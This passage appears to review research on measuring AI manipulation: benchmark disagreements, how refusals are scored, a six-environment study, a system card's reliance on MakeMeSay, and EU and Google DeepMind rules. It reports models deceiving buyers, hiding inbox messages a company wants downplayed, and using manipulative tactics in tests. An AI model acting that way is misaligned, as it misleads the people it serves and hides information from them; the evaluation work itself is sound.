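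The simulated listener is another limitation, because people may respond differently from GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers replaced it with a Claude model in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. However, Reduce Meat used two simulated characters, one easier to persuade, and the rankings for the two correlated at −0.30. The most persuasive model can therefore depend on the listener, even within one test. Using the same listener across tests should have made them agree more, although a listener that is too easily persuaded could hide differences between the best models.

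### Ability and willingness

Some models refuse to manipulate, and the researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. If an attempt either succeeds or fails and refusals never persuade, the score is:

score = share of tasks the model attempts × success rate when it does

A model may score low on a manipulation test because it can't manipulate or because it won't. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it would play.

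When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out open refusals and empty attempts, average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.34. But they did not leave out corrections. In False Claim, the model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, and some models wrote a correction instead. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. The fifteen models refused or corrected the claim in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, and those that did so more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.81).

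The ranking changed greatly when the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol then persuaded the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. But it supported the claim in only 36% of its paragraphs, so if its corrections persuaded nobody, its overall score would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that persuaded at the median rate but declined only 12% of the time would score 55% and look more dangerous. Scoring only the supporting paragraphs also raised False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38, so much of its disagreement with them came from differences in how willing models were to support the false claim.

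Scoring only genuine attempts also has a drawback, because the model's responses determine which tasks count. If GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the most absurd claims and defended the plausible ones, its 91% would overstate its ability. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model defended, though there might be few of these.

The same problem arose in an experiment with people, when GPT-5.2 argued against most of the conspiracy theories it was told to promote. A company that controls access to its model can count this behaviour as a safeguard, but it is less reassuring when someone can remove the safeguards, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Developers can measure a model's ability more directly by testing it before its final safety training, but most academic researchers can only test the finished model.

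### Six ways to misbehave

Willingness to manipulate also depends on the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. They defined manipulation much as Akbulut and colleagues did, but scored it with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge.

| Environment | What the researchers counted |
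|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating what the goods are worth to the model by more than 10% |
| Debate | Moving a simulated jury at least 10 points towards the false side |
| Village commons | The share of tokens that the model keeps out of a common pool |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer's questions |
| Committee | Privately overrating a candidate that the model has a reason to favour |
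| Inbox triage | Hiding messages on a topic that the company wants to play down |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each environment by how much they manipulated when their instructions expressly allowed it. Across the first five environments, the average rank correlation between pairs of environments was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. These figures exclude the inbox, which the researchers added later to test a prediction. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. The researchers conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate across tasks.

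That may be right, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With six models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so even the strongest results, −0.60 and 0.55, could be due to chance. Averaging ten correlations helps, but the benefit is limited because they all come from the same six models.

The environments also measure different things. The debate score depends on whether the jury changed its mind, whereas the sales score depends on what the model said, whether or not the buyer believed it. Keeping tokens out of the pool may be selfishness rather than manipulation. The committee score comes from a private rating made before any discussion, when the model has not yet tried to influence anyone. Low correlations between these scores show that one can't replace another, but they don't show that manipulation in a narrower sense varies from task to task.

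Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the incentives and how hard it was to succeed honestly. Difficulty mattered most where the model could misstate facts, as in sales. Instructions or incentives mattered most in bargaining and the village, where the researchers thought the model would be tempted to misrepresent what it would do. They predicted that the inbox would follow the second pattern, and it did, so a tester who varied only the wording of the instructions would learn a lot about the inbox but little about sales. Even in the inbox, Llama 3.3 still hid about a fifth of the relevant messages after being told never to let the topic affect its decisions, while Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none when given permission.

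### Acting on a single score

A correlation of 0.25 is of little use for making decisions. If a model comes last of fifteen on one test, seven places below the middle, its expected position on another test is only about a quarter as far below the middle, or roughly tenth.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) nevertheless bases its assessment of harmful manipulation on MakeMeSay alone. The concern it describes is that a model could be used for large disinformation campaigns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a smaller Grok model, and xAI concluded that it does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at a particularly simple test.

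This choice has some merit. xAI tested the model before adding safeguards, so the low score is less likely to reflect refusals. Of the three reliable manipulation tests, MakeMeSay also agreed best with the other tests (a correlation of 0.52 with their average ranking). But slipping a codeword into a conversation is a very different task from spreading disinformation. The older Grok 4 won only 13% of its MakeMeSay games, yet it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. A low MakeMeSay score is therefore not reassuring about harder tasks, which evidently require different skills.

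Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, and reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. They want regulators to ask what the model had to do and how the developer scored refusals. The results of each test should also be reported separately, because averaging tests that hardly correlate would let a good result on one hide a bad result on another. This matters because a fraudster needs the model to be good at only one kind of manipulation.

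### What the rules ask for

The right tests also depend on how a rule defines manipulation. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies only if all its conditions are met: a forbidden technique, the objective or effect of distorting behaviour, and actual or likely harm. A harmful outcome without a forbidden technique is therefore not enough, so Akbulut and colleagues are only half right to describe this as a definition based mainly on harmful outcomes.

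According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. If so, a regulator would not have to decide whether a language model can have intentions, although the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" could be read as requiring intent.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, not products built on those models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues say the Code, too, defines harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. The Code will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. When reliable tests disagree as much as these nine do, it is hard to say which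 is the state of the art, and a low score on one can't conclusively rule out the risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold. A model reaches it if its "manipulative capabilities" could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. The threshold is defined by effect and harm and does not specify which techniques count as manipulative.

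The table shows what each kind of test could contribute to such a decision.

| Kind of test | Technique | Effect on the person | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion or behaviour change | Usually not measured | Measured, whatever caused it | Stand-ins such as a small donation |
| True against false claims | Accuracy of the claims | Measured | False beliefs |
| Rational benchmark | Not measured | Difference from what the facts support | Worse choices in a game |
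| Hidden aim | Concealment, set by the researcher | Measured | Bad choices with low or imaginary stakes |
| Counting tactics | Measured, if on the list | Not measured | Not measured |
| Automated contests | Partly set by the task | Measured on a simulated listener | Not measured |

Combining two rows does not satisfy Article 5, because the technique itself has to distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Assigning a tactic at random would show whether it caused the change, but an experimenter would also have to test whether people who encountered the tactic understood their options as well as people who had not. Significant harm is harder to establish because researchers can't ethically cause it, so the evidence would have to come from how people fare when they use real products.

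Google DeepMind's threshold is easier to test, because most of what it requires can be checked by measuring the effect. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relies mainly on an early experiment with 610 people. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than information cards did, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The company decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. A threshold based on effects is cautious in one respect, because a model that changed minds on a dangerous scale would reach it even if its arguments were perfectly good.

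In Google DeepMind's assessment, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. The company saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and says it will keep monitoring the behaviour. By the company's threshold, the newer model is no closer to being dangerous. But if manipulation harms people whether or not it works, as El-Sayed and colleagues think, the newer model is worse.
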